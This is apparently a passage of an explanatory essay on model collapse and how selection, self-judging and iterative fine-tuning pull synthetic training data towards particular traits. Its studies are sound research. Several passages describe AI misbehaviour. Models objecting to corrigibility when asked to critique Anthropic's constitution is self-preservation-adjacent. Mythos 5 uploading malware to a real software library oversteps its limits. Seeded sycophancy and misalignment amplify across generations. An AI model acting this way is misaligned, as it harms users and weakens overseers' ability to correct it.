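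Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same contrast for linear models fitted by least squares. Error grows with every generation when new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed limit when each generation trains on the original dataset and all the output produced since. The proof covers a simple class of models with a fixed target, and it requires the training set to keep growing.

Replacement can also avoid unlimited error if the synthetic batches grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows this for a class of models with a fixed number of parameters, provided the number of synthetic samples in each batch grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations. Later errors then shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The estimate can still end up away from the true value, because a larger synthetic sample reproduces the previous model's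 mistakes more precisely.

The Beta example behaves differently under replacement and accumulation. In each row below, the first learner sees 40 statements from the world, and every later generation adds 40 more. The percentages are expected beliefs, and the true value is 30 per cent.

| What later learners see | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 40 statements, all from the previous learner | 40% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
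| Latest 40 statements, 10 of them from the world | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| All statements so far, with no new ones from the world | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All statements so far, with 10 of each new 40 from the world | 40% | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Accumulating data without adding new outside data stops the belief from climbing towards the prior, but it also preserves the first learner's error. With a steady supply of outside data, the belief approaches the truth but takes about 16,000 generations to come within one percentage point. Learners who accumulated the same outside statements and ignored the model-written ones would get that close in 46 generations. Keeping everything is safer than replacing everything, but if outside data can be reliably separated from model output that adds no information, using only the outside data is much better.

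In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data*, Bertrand and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can stay stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the proportion of real data is large enough. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, note that this analysis introduces no new data over time.

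The experiments that Wang and colleagues review are less reassuring. Martínez and colleagues (2023) kept the original dataset and repeatedly added synthetic data, and performance declined over the generations. When Briesch and colleagues (2023) added new real text to a language-model loop, the output stayed mostly coherent but became less varied. Neither finding refutes the theorem for linear models, because error can stay below a limit and still be unacceptably large.

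### When more data leads back to the truth

Wang and colleagues prove a stronger result than a limit on error. In their set-up, each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model, and the next model learns from everything collected so far. It does not need to know which items are real. If 1 − a is the real share of each round's new data, the distance from the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

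t^(−min(p, 1 − a)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and 1 − a are equal. Here t is the number of rounds, and p describes how quickly the same method would improve on real data alone. With p = 0.5, for example, real data may fall to just over half of the total without slowing the guaranteed rate. Below half, the outside share sets the speed.

The number of rounds needed to reduce the error then rises steeply as the outside share falls. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many rounds when a quarter of the new data are real, and about 1,000 times as many when a tenth are. The error in the last row of the table follows this pattern, shrinking roughly in proportion to t^(−0.25).

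The theorem applies to many kinds of model, but it assumes that every round's real data are independent samples from one fixed target distribution. It also assumes that the learning method improves at the required rate for a whole family of target distributions, including their mixtures. If the real data have a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased distribution at the same speed. They can still converge to the true distribution if later data collection gradually corrects the bias.

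*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They studied regression, in which a model learns to predict a number, and showed that even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. They held the quality of the synthetic data fixed as the training set grew. Suppose 99 per cent of statements come from a world where 30 per cent are "yes", and 1 per cent come from a fixed model whose statements are 80 per cent "yes". The combined share of "yes" is 30.5 per cent, so a learner that fits the mixture will not converge on 30 per cent, however many statements it collects.

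In Wang and colleagues' loop, the synthetic data improve because a better model generates each new batch. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on where the model text comes from. A web corpus contains text from both kinds of source. An old chatbot's articles, copied across the web for years, resemble the fixed source, while new output from models that keep learning from real data is closer to the improving one.

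*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) gives a more limited guarantee. When the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold, the successive models converge to a "stable ball", a region they then do not leave. The paper measures distance with the Fisher–Rao metric, under which two distributions are far apart if samples make them easy to distinguish. The guarantee bounds the error but does not imply that it goes to zero.

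### One outside data point per generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) makes the most striking claim about how much outside data prevents this loss. *Physical Review Letters* published a version in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author. The paper studies exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. Fitting such a model requires only a few averages computed from the data.

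The paper first considers maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. When all the data come from the previous model, each average keeps the same expected value, but its actual value moves by chance. Eventually every sample has the same value, and the average can no longer change. The paper calls this outcome collapse.

Collapse can take a very long time. In the simplest example, a set of independent two-way choices, the remaining variation falls to 37 per cent of its original level after about M generations, where M is the number of samples in each generation, so with a million samples it takes about a million generations. Models with more parameters lose variety faster. Rare items disappear long before complete collapse, so losing them is the more pressing concern.

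Jangjoo and colleagues then found that adding a single outside data point in every generation prevented collapse in their examples, even when the number of model samples approached infinity. *Lost in Retraining*, Foffano's article for the ICTP research institute in Trieste, quotes Marsili as saying that "a single new data point is enough". King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* also describes the remedy as a single point from outside the loop. Neither makes clear that the model receives an outside point in every generation. One of the simulations ran for ten million generations, so it used ten million outside points. A point added only once would disappear the next time the data were replaced.

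Preventing collapse also does not guarantee an accurate model. Suppose the true share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question is 30 per cent. Under the paper's formula for the long-run distribution of models, the average estimate is also 30 per cent, but with one outside data point per generation the standard deviation is 26 percentage points. About a fifth of the time, the model would put the share below 5 per cent. With ten outside points the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and with a hundred it is about 3. Once the number of model samples is large, adding more does not reduce this spread.

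Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior can prevent collapse without outside data, as can regularisation, a common training technique that discourages extreme parameter values. But the chain then stays diverse because it keeps returning to the learner's own preferences, the pull that Griffiths and Kalish described, whatever the world is like. They observe that maximum likelihood amplifies biases in the initial data, while priors and regularisation emphasise biases built into the method. In one of their Poisson examples, the chain still collapsed to zero with a prior, and outside data was needed to prevent this.

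They caution that the result does not mean one document would protect a language model, because large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. The result also contrasts with experiments that Shumailov and several co-authors reported in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, reintroducing a small fraction of the original data in each generation slowed degradation in those experiments but did not prevent eventual collapse.

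### Bounded error can still be wrong

Much of this dispute is about what counts as collapse. Shumailov and colleagues say early collapse begins when rare content is lost, while Jangjoo and colleagues require variation to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, and *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether more data stop helping. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions, some of which conflict. They argue that several of the most feared scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data, and are easy to avoid.

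Gwern makes this objection too. It holds for the most extreme scenarios, but someone responsible for a corpus also needs to know about less severe losses.

The Beta chain with ten outside statements per generation shows why. Its belief settles at 55 per cent, its output remains varied, and its expected error stops growing. It has not collapsed by the definitions that require unlimited error or vanishing variety, even though most of its statements are "yes" when most should be "no". An observer who compared only recent generations would see a stable average and have no reason to suspect a problem.

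A bound also applies only to the quantity measured. A model's average error over a whole corpus may stay small while the model loses coverage of a rare disease or a minority dialect, because rare content contributes little to the average. Shumailov and colleagues stress that such content is often important to marginalised groups and for understanding complex systems. A keeper should therefore track named rare items and groups separately, and compare them with outside data instead of with the previous generation.

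### What an archive cannot supply

One practical response is to preserve a large collection of text from before models wrote much of the web and include it in every generation's training data. This protects rare words and old facts from sampling loss and keeps the error bounded under the conditions Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe. But the collection contains only what people had recorded by the time it closed, including their mistakes.

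*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a general limit on closed loops, in which a model's training signal comes only from its own output and random chance. Repeated training in such a loop cannot systematically increase the model's information about the target. In the authors' work on instruction-following evaluation, a model acting as judge gave plausible critiques at every step, but quality collapsed over time and nothing inside the loop revealed it. New human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed independent reference would each break the closed loop. An archive also serves as a fixed reference, but only for the material it contains.

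Suppose the true share of "yes" statements falls from 30 to 10 per cent after an archive closes. In a chain that takes ten statements per generation from the archive, the expected belief stays at 55 per cent. If the ten come from the present world instead, it falls to 45 per cent, which is still far too high but does reflect the change.

Wang and colleagues' positive theorem also depends on a continuing supply of real data, and it assumes a fixed target, so it doesn't cover changes in the world. If a drug turns out to have a new side effect, no mixture of old documents and model rewrites can establish it. Patients have to report the symptoms, someone has to investigate them, and the results have to appear in the corpus often enough to outweigh the older statements that the drug is safe.

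## Working out which way a model's preferences pull the data

In the previous examples the data drifted even though nobody chose among the outputs, but in practice a person or model usually does. A user enlarges one picture out of four, or a language model grades its own drafts, and the next model is trained on the chosen outputs. Even a mild preference can compound over the generations. Whoever maintains the data can predict the direction of the drift from what the judge favours and how much the candidates differ.

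### Keeping one sample of K

Ferbach and colleagues describe selection as a repeated choice. The current model draws K samples, and a curator keeps one of them. The chance that the curator keeps sample x is

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K samples),

where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much curators like x. The next model trains on the kept samples and draws K new ones, and so on. It helps to call e^r the weight of a sample, because the ratio of two weights gives the odds between them. If one sample's reward is 0.69 higher than another's, its weight is twice as large, and the curator picks it twice as often. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models and DPO.

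When K is large, the luck of the draw averages out and the rule becomes

new share = old share × weight / average weight.

Suppose a certain kind of text makes up 10 per cent of a model's output and curators favour it two to one. Its odds start at 1 to 9 and double every round. Its share is 18 per cent after one round, 78 per cent after five, and 99 per cent after ten, so the other kind of text almost disappears even if no curator dislikes it.

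The speed depends on how much the candidates differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average weight by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of the weight / largest weight.

The lemma is about the average of e^r, not of r itself. In the example, the favoured share gains 8 percentage points in the first round and 17 in the fourth, when the two kinds are about equally common. It gains less than one point in the tenth round, because nearly everything the curator can choose from is already the favoured kind. Eventually the variance falls to zero and the average weight reaches its maximum.

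Only the outputs with the highest reward survive, and they keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a scoring rule gives every correct answer the same top score, selection removes the incorrect answers and leaves the mix of correct ones unchanged. If the rule also gives a little extra for polish, the most polished answers eventually replace the rest. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that this end point is unstable when no outside data arrive, meaning that a small change in the reward can produce a completely different result. For example, two kinds of text with equal weights keep their proportions forever, apart from sampling loss, but if one has a 1 per cent edge, it eventually fills the corpus.

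Repeated selection is also equivalent to preference training. After t rounds with large K, an item's share is proportional to its original share times e^(t × r), which is the solution given earlier for preference training, with the penalty β equal to 1/t. Ten rounds of picking favourites therefore have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β set to 0.1, even if the people picking only wanted a nice picture and no developer decided to train on their taste.

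Small values of K slow this down, because a share cannot grow more than K-fold in one round. With pairs, the favoured text in the example goes from 10 to 13 per cent in the first round instead of 18. It reaches 34 per cent after five rounds and 73 per cent after ten. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, it reaches 15 per cent after the first round.

All of this assumes that the model can learn any distribution exactly, that samples are unlimited, and that the reward stays fixed. In practice, judges change and a corpus usually includes text from several models, which complicates any forecast over many generations.

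### Outside data as a brake

If half of each round's data instead comes from the original source, where the favoured text still makes up 10 per cent, the favoured share of all the data rises to about 23 per cent after five rounds and settles at 25 per cent. It stays there because selection raises the favoured share of the model's output from 25 to 40 per cent, and averaging that with the source's 10 per cent gives 25 again.

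Zhao and colleagues give the general result for large K. If a is the model's part of the mixture, then

settled share = outside share × (1 − a) / (1 − a × weight / average weight),

where the average weight is the one in the settled state. In the example it is 1.25, so the formula multiplies the favoured text's outside share by 2.5 and everything else's by 0.83.

| Outside part of each round's data | Where the favoured text settles |
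|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 82% |
| None | 100% |

Outside data limit the pull but do not remove it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, as long as curators prefer some outputs to others, the loop cannot settle at the original distribution, and the average weight stays above its starting value. With half the data from outside, even a curator who rejected everything except the favoured text could not push its share above 55 per cent. If curators favour the text by only 10 per cent, its share settles at 11 per cent with the same mixture, but would reach 93 per cent after 50 rounds with no outside data.

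Convergence is harder to prove for small K. Zhao and colleagues prove it when the share of outside data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for pairs and three quarters for sets of four. They leave open what happens below that threshold. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since pairs with exactly half outside data still settle at 14 per cent in the two-kind example.

They also allow for curators who disagree. Only the average weight an item receives then matters, so a few people with strong tastes can have as much effect as many people with mild ones. If nine raters in ten are indifferent and the tenth gives some kind of text eleven times the normal weight, that text averages twice the normal weight. This holds exactly only in their set-up, where each candidate gets its own independent judgement. A single rater who compares all the candidates has less effect, because they can pick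 only one winner.

The effect of outside data depends on where they enter the pipeline. In the table, they go straight into the corpus. Many developers instead run human text and model text through the same quality filter, so the filter's preferences affect the outside data too. In the half-and-half example, the favoured text would then settle at 40 per cent instead of 25. Developers who want outside data to limit drift need to let some of them bypass the filter, or at least check them with a different one.

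### Tastes that nobody wrote down

A reward can favour something its designer never mentioned. Ferbach and colleagues show this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. They trained an image generator on it and then ran ten rounds of selection. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a rule based on a separate classifier selected 2,500 of them to train the next version. When the reward increased with the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. This was expected, because an image the classifier was sure showed an aeroplane got up to 148 times the weight of one it was sure showed something else.

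In another run, the rule rewarded the classifier's confidence in any image class, which is similar to what many quality filters do. The rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so those classes grew and the rest shrank. When selected images made up only a third of the data and real photographs made up the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose for a time before levelling off. The generators were small, and the main plots each show one run, though three repeats gave similar curves.

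People's tastes pass into training data in the same way. The image dataset LAION-Aesthetics consists of pictures, some of them AI-generated, that a reward model selected. That model had learned from ratings in another dataset, whose raters were, according to its documentation, a narrow group, mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. A developer who trains on the selected images brings those raters' tastes into the new model without seeing the ratings.

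So a keeper can work out what a filter favours more reliably by measuring each trait among the candidates and again among the kept items than by reading the rubric. If 100 of 1,000 candidates have some trait, and 36 of the 200 kept items have it, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.22. The filter then favours the trait about two to one, whether or not anybody asked for it. The random sample of rejected items in a filter's record makes this comparison possible.

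### A forecast from the first round

A five-week course project published in July 2026 tested whether such measurements can predict where a language model ends up. The author fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two unusual dispositions: some versions preferred risky gambles, and others described their own coding habits as insecure. Each version then went through a loop. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept two, and the model trained on those. After each round, the author measured the disposition again on prompts not used in training.

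The forecast borrows from animal breeding. A breeder who selects for one trait will also shift any other trait that goes with it, and the size of the shift depends on how much the animals vary and how strongly the two traits correlate. Here, spread is the standard deviation of the disposition among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the disposition and the judge's preferences. The predicted shift is

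average of the kept answers − average of all six = spread × agreement.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread of 0.3 multiplied by an agreement of 0.5 would give a shift of 0.15. The product needs almost no scaling because, if scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Across 367 rounds, the product explained 80 per cent of the variance in the actual shifts.

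The other part of the forecast is that the next model's disposition will equal the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Over whole runs, a forecast of the final disposition using only first-round measurements was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for no change. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds, as one would expect if selection uses up the variety it depends on.

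Two interventions, each tried in a single experiment, also fit the theory. In one run, the six answers had become so alike that the disposition had stopped changing. The author added answers from the base model, the version without the installed disposition, and the judge's preference began to move the model again. New data therefore strengthen the judge's influence when they add variety to the answers it chooses from, but weaken it when they bypass the judge. In another run, the disposition had climbed near the top of the scale, but it fell after the author replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answers.

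The results cover only short runs of two small model families and two dispositions. The measure of insecure coding is indirect, because a frozen copy of the base model scored the fine-tuned model's descriptions of its habits, and nobody tested its code. Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge that prefers bold answers in one batch may not prefer them in the next, after training has changed what the batch contains. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, these changes were enough to send some runs up and others down. A first-round forecast can serve as an early warning, but spread and agreement should be measured again every generation.

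### When the model is its own judge

So far the judge has been separate from the model. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers. It writes several answers to each prompt, then grades them as instructed, for instance for accuracy and clarity. The developer pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trains the model on the pairs, often with DPO. The updated model then writes and grades the next batch. This is cheap, and it can work when grading is easier than writing, as when a model can spot an arithmetic slip that it sometimes makes. But the reward is no longer fixed, because each round of training also changes the grader.

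Suppose, as an extreme case, that a judge favours answers in proportion to how likely it would be to write them itself. If it writes one kind of answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, selection squares each share, and the first kind rises to 69 per cent of the total. If each newly trained model then becomes the judge, the preference strengthens, and the share rises to 84 per cent in the second round and 96 per cent in the third. If the developer keeps the original model as the judge throughout, the share after three rounds is only 84 per cent. In both cases, selection favours whichever kind was more common at the start, regardless of merit. Freezing an old model as judge therefore slows the loop, but selection still depends on a model's own preferences.

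Real judges do not score answers this way, and a good grading instruction moves them further from it. Still, Song and colleagues found that acceptance scores rose in code models while correctness fell, as one would expect when a judge and a writer make the same mistakes.

Written principles are one way to give the judge some outside guidance. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, and the company relies less on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). When a model ranks responses by the principles, as Claude does, it also produces preference data without a human rater. Unlike selection, revision can add something that none of the original drafts had, so the rule that a filter cannot add anything new does not apply to it.

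People wrote most of the principles, but the model interprets them in each case. If the principle is to choose the more honest of two answers and one contains a lie, the principle largely determines the choice. If both are honest, the model chooses by whatever else it favours, such as length, a confident tone or familiar phrasing. As training removes the dishonest answers, a growing share of comparisons will be between two honest ones, so the principle's influence will fade while the model's other preferences persist. A developer can counter this by letting the model declare ties and discarding the tied pairs.

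### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is hard to prove, because a strong model that picks its own answers over a weaker model's 70 per cent of the time may simply be right. To isolate bias, an evaluator needs pairs of answers of equal quality, one from the model being tested and one from another source. An outside check should find no difference between them, as when two programs pass the same tests or two solutions reach the known answer. The evaluator hides the names and shows the model each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever answer they see first. An unbiased judge should then choose its own answer half the time.

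Two answers that score equally on a check can still differ in quality, as when two programs pass the same tests but one is easier to read. Showing the same pairs to independent raters helps to account for such differences. If a model picks its own answers 60 per cent of the time and the raters pick those answers 52 per cent of the time, self-preference accounts for about 8 percentage points, not the 10 suggested by comparison with an even split. An evaluator needs about 780 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55 per cent from an even split.

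A bias of that size is small in a single comparison but can compound over rounds. A rate of 55 per cent corresponds to odds of 1.22 to 1. Suppose 10 per cent of candidates have a trait that marks them as the judge's own kind of writing. In a closed loop with large K, the judge would raise that share to 45 per cent in ten rounds. If half the data came from outside, it would settle at 12 per cent. The proportion of outside data therefore matters far more than whether the judge's rate is 55 or 53 per cent.

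The effect of self-preference also depends on the pipeline. In self-rewarding training, every candidate comes from the same model, so a general preference for its own work cancels out, and only a preference for its more typical answers can have an effect. Where a gate receives both human and model text, the bias raises the model's share of the corpus and so weakens the brake. If the keeper plans an even mixture and the candidates are equal numbers of human and model documents of equal quality, the same judge keeps 55 model documents for every 45 human ones.

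### Asking models about their successors' principles

A model can have more influence by commenting on the principles themselves than through any label, because those principles determine what later judges reward. Anthropic asks Claude models for feedback on Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that several models commented on drafts and "in many cases" wrote first-draft text for the human authors. Anthropic also seeks feedback from current models on the published framework and plans more formal ways to do so. When it retires a model, it interviews the model and records any preferences about how the company develops and uses future ones. Askell and colleagues hope that a later edition may include contributions from "the very model being trained on the document".

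Their main reason is that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle. A model can abandon them under pressure or rationalise them away, whereas values it has examined and endorsed should hold up better. They add that Anthropic wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with something after reflection. The company is also unsure whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and has committed to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it.

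Another, more practical argument is that when a model reads a passage in an unintended way, it shows the writers early how its successor may read it. Askell and colleagues expect the document to be unclear or even contradictory in places. People can check the model's comments on such passages against the text, so they can use them without trusting the model's values.

One objection is that training on the constitution may have produced the model's opinion of it. *Section 7*, a summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which four models each saw the full constitution 25 times and answered whether they endorsed it. Mythos Preview endorsed it in the opening sentence of all 25 responses, and in each one it pointed out the circularity of asking a model to judge the specification it was trained on. Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after working through tensions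 in it. Sonnet 4.6 endorsed it in 48 per cent of its responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent.

These rates show that training by Anthropic does not guarantee a yes, but they are weak evidence of whether the document is good. A higher rate could mean that a model understands the document better, that training on it worked better, or that the model is more inclined to please. The 25 responses are also not equivalent to 25 separate reviewers, because they all come from the same weights. If the model has a blind spot, it will probably affect all 25.

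A refusal to endorse may carry more information than an endorsement. Suppose a model trained on the document endorses 95 per cent of its sound provisions and 85 per cent of its flawed ones, and a fifth of all provisions are flawed. If the model endorses a provision, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 20 to 18 per cent. If the model refuses, the chance rises to 43 per cent. Training towards agreement makes a model likely to endorse even flawed provisions, whereas an objection goes against that training. This argument weakens if models learn that developers welcome criticism. According to another summary on the site that published *Section 7*, one model's reasoning before its answer covered both the danger of endorsing the document to please and that of "performing criticism to seem independent".

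The content of the objections is harder to interpret. When asked in the same test for the weakest provision, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 named the corrigibility framework in 40 to 80 per cent of their responses. Corrigibility here means that a model does not undermine people's efforts to correct it or shut it down. The models objected that asking a model for deference while hoping it endorses the reasons for it is unstable. They may be right, and Askell and colleagues list much the same tension among their open problems. But the models had just read that list, so their agreement is weak evidence that they found the problem independently.

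The provision also exists for cases where a model's judgement is faulty. Askell and colleagues warn that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and they want people to be able to correct these before they spread. One way they could spread is through the model's comments on the next model's principles. If Anthropic relaxed the provision because models disliked it, a flawed model could help to remove the safeguard against its own flaws. Nobody can yet reliably tell a flawed model from a sound one that would object in the same words.

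A model's behavior may also differ from what it says about the constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said at a panel that he would not claim Claude always follows the constitution. In one case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. This arguably broke one of the constitution's firmest rules. A test in which Mythos 5 endorsed every provision would not have revealed the problem.

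The outside data in this loop comes from people who don't work at Anthropic. More than a dozen of them, including a California judge and a Vatican official, commented on the constitution. One of the reviewers, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution that flows "from the governed". Model feedback does not change that, because Anthropic chooses which comments to accept.

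In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi wants a firmer commitment that Anthropic will always ask both Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and will say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give the models a say but no veto, and the record would let outsiders see whose views were shaping the document. Thezvi also expects the constitution, and much of the discussion about it, to spread through the training data of future models, including those of other companies. That makes it difficult to change the document silently. It also makes an independent opinion harder to find, because a developer who asks another company's model may get arguments that earlier Claude models and their critics put online.

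## Testing whether a trait grows from one generation to the next

Developers can check a forecast of drift by running the loop on a small scale. They give a model a trait, have it write data, train the next model on that data, and measure whether the trait fades, holds steady or grows. In the experiments published so far, these traits mostly faded or held steady when each new model started from a clean copy of the original. They grew most reliably when training continued from the previous model's weights and rewarded its newest answers.

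### How to run the test

1. Fine-tune an initial model on examples of the trait. The result is the seed model.
2. Have the latest model write answers or documents from a fixed set of prompts.
3. Train the next model on that output, starting from either the initial model or the latest one.
4. Score the new model on separate prompts that never change, both for the trait and for the general quality of its writing.
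5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The scoring prompts should give the model a chance to show the trait without instructing it to. The test also needs two control chains, one with no seeded trait and one in which real data replace the model's output. If the score also rises in the first, the seeded trait can't be the whole cause, and if it also rises in the second, the model's output can't be.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, count a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, it scores at least 15 points above the seed model on a scale from 1 to 100. They chose 15 to stay above the noise in their scores. The rule misses slow change, because a trait that gained two points per generation would not count as growing until the eighth. Testing one chain isn't enough, since random seeds can change the outcome. Even if ten chains show no growth,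 the true share of chains that show growth could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Seven traits and little growth

An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing, and this is roughly what Roe and colleagues found for most of their training. They seeded models with one of seven traits:

- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
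- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment, seeded with reckless financial advice
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, which they scored as general caution because they thought the narrow belief unlikely to survive many rounds

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 prompts per trait. After the seed round, the models were trained only on their predecessors' unfiltered output.

In two of the three training methods, every round began with a fresh copy of the initial model. In one method, ordinary fine-tuning on chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later round had 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets did not produce more growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed about level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds.

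The other method, synthetic-document training, used free-form documents that imitated model-written text on the web. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs (about 4 per cent). In one 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

Griffiths and Kalish's analysis of a chain of Bayesian learners would explain why traits faded with little data and held with more, but not why a few grew. A fresh copy of the initial model resembles a learner whose prior is against the trait, and that prior has more influence when the dataset is small.

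Roe and colleagues then reran chat-training settings that had produced growth, using new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats showed growth. When they retrained the seed model too, only one of 170 did. The second figure overstates how fragile growth is, because many retrained seed models never picked up the trait and so had nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples pushed the score past 5, and 16 pushed it past 40. Results also varied widely by trait. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats and superstitious optimism in none of 20.

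### Why continual preference training makes traits grow

The third method was DPO. After the seed round, the preferred answer in each pair always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, regardless of content. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. Each round continued from the latest model's weights. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

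This set-up rewards distance from the initial model. The two answers in a pair differ mainly in whatever the latest model has acquired, so training towards one and away from the other pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. DPO penalises drift, through β, but only relative to the model that began the round. That model has already drifted too, so the penalty does not pull later models back towards the initial one.

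A rough calculation shows how restarting from the initial model each round can make a trait shrink rather than grow. Here, the lead is the latest model's log-odds of showing the trait minus the initial model's. If each round of training adds half the current lead to the model it starts from, continuing from the latest model multiplies the lead by 1.5 each round, and by about 7.6 over five rounds. Restarting from the initial model leaves only the added half, so the lead halves each round and falls to 1/32 of its original size after five.

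In the experiments, growth nearly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per round, and its score stopped rising after the second round. Restarting removes the automatic build-up, but a trait can still grow under heavy training. According to the calculation, a restarted chain will grow if a round of training adds more than the whole lead.

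Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model. So keeping the rejected answers up to date does not protect a developer if the latest model shows more of the trait than the one before it. But continuing from the latest weights is not enough by itself to cause growth. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they trained one model continually on its own documents, without preference pairs.

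They used small datasets, single-turn conversations and models from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, so they did not test the scale or variety of a leading developer's pipeline. They propose adding rounds of fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset to the DPO loop, but did not try it. No judge read the answers, so their preference for the newest model is more consistent than any real user's. In the July 2026 course project, a judge did compare the answers, and the trait could increase or decrease depending on what the judge favoured.

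### Growth and the quality of the writing

In ordinary fine-tuning and document training, the writing usually got worse when a trait grew. By the end, the superstitiously optimistic model scored near the maximum for its trait, but its answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. The misaligned documents became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since nobody would deploy such a model and a simple quality filter would reject much of its output.

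That protection has gaps. When sycophancy grew under ordinary fine-tuning, the answers became formulaic praise but stayed fluent, even while endorsing plans such as stopping medication. Under continual DPO, most runs of superstitious optimism kept high coherence scores. Average sentence length fell sharply in the DPO example that Roe and colleagues examined, so tests should include simple measures of form alongside a judge's rating.

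An earlier paper, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025), reports that a right-leaning bias in GPT-2, a small older model, kept growing over rounds of training even when countermeasures reduced model collapse. Different sets of neurons appeared to be responsible for the two effects. Anyone who has prevented collapse should still measure bias separately.

### When users' reactions change the data

In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the prompts did not change in response to the model. In a real service they do, because people whom the model serves badly may leave and stop contributing data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of feedback. "Performative" here means that using a model changes the data it later receives.

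In the main task, models continued American news articles. The first training set held 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones. The researchers then lowered the left-leaning share each generation, to simulate users gradually leaving, and trained on the models' own continuations. They used a classifier to measure the political leaning of each model's continuations of 1,000 test articles. An unbiased model should score about 50 per cent. The control runs used real text instead of the model's, with the same shift in the mix of articles.

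| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Right-leaning at the start | After three more generations |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the latest model, model text | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Continued from the latest model, real text | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Restarted from the base model, model text | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Restarted from the base model, real text | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The shifting mix raised the score by four or five points even in the controls, which used real text. That is a quarter of the rise in the continued chain and more than half of the rise in the restarted one. Model text added about 12 points when training continued and four when it restarted. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the size of the test set alone, so the four-point difference is less certain.

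Keeping the old data, including the original articles, slowed the growth of the bias but did not reverse it. In a second task, which measured a preference for non-creative answers, keeping the old data worked much better and came close to the results with real data.

In a third task, the gap between the models' accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems shrank, but partly because the synthetic data lowered accuracy overall. Anyone who tracked only the gap, as a measure of fairness, would record this as an improvement.

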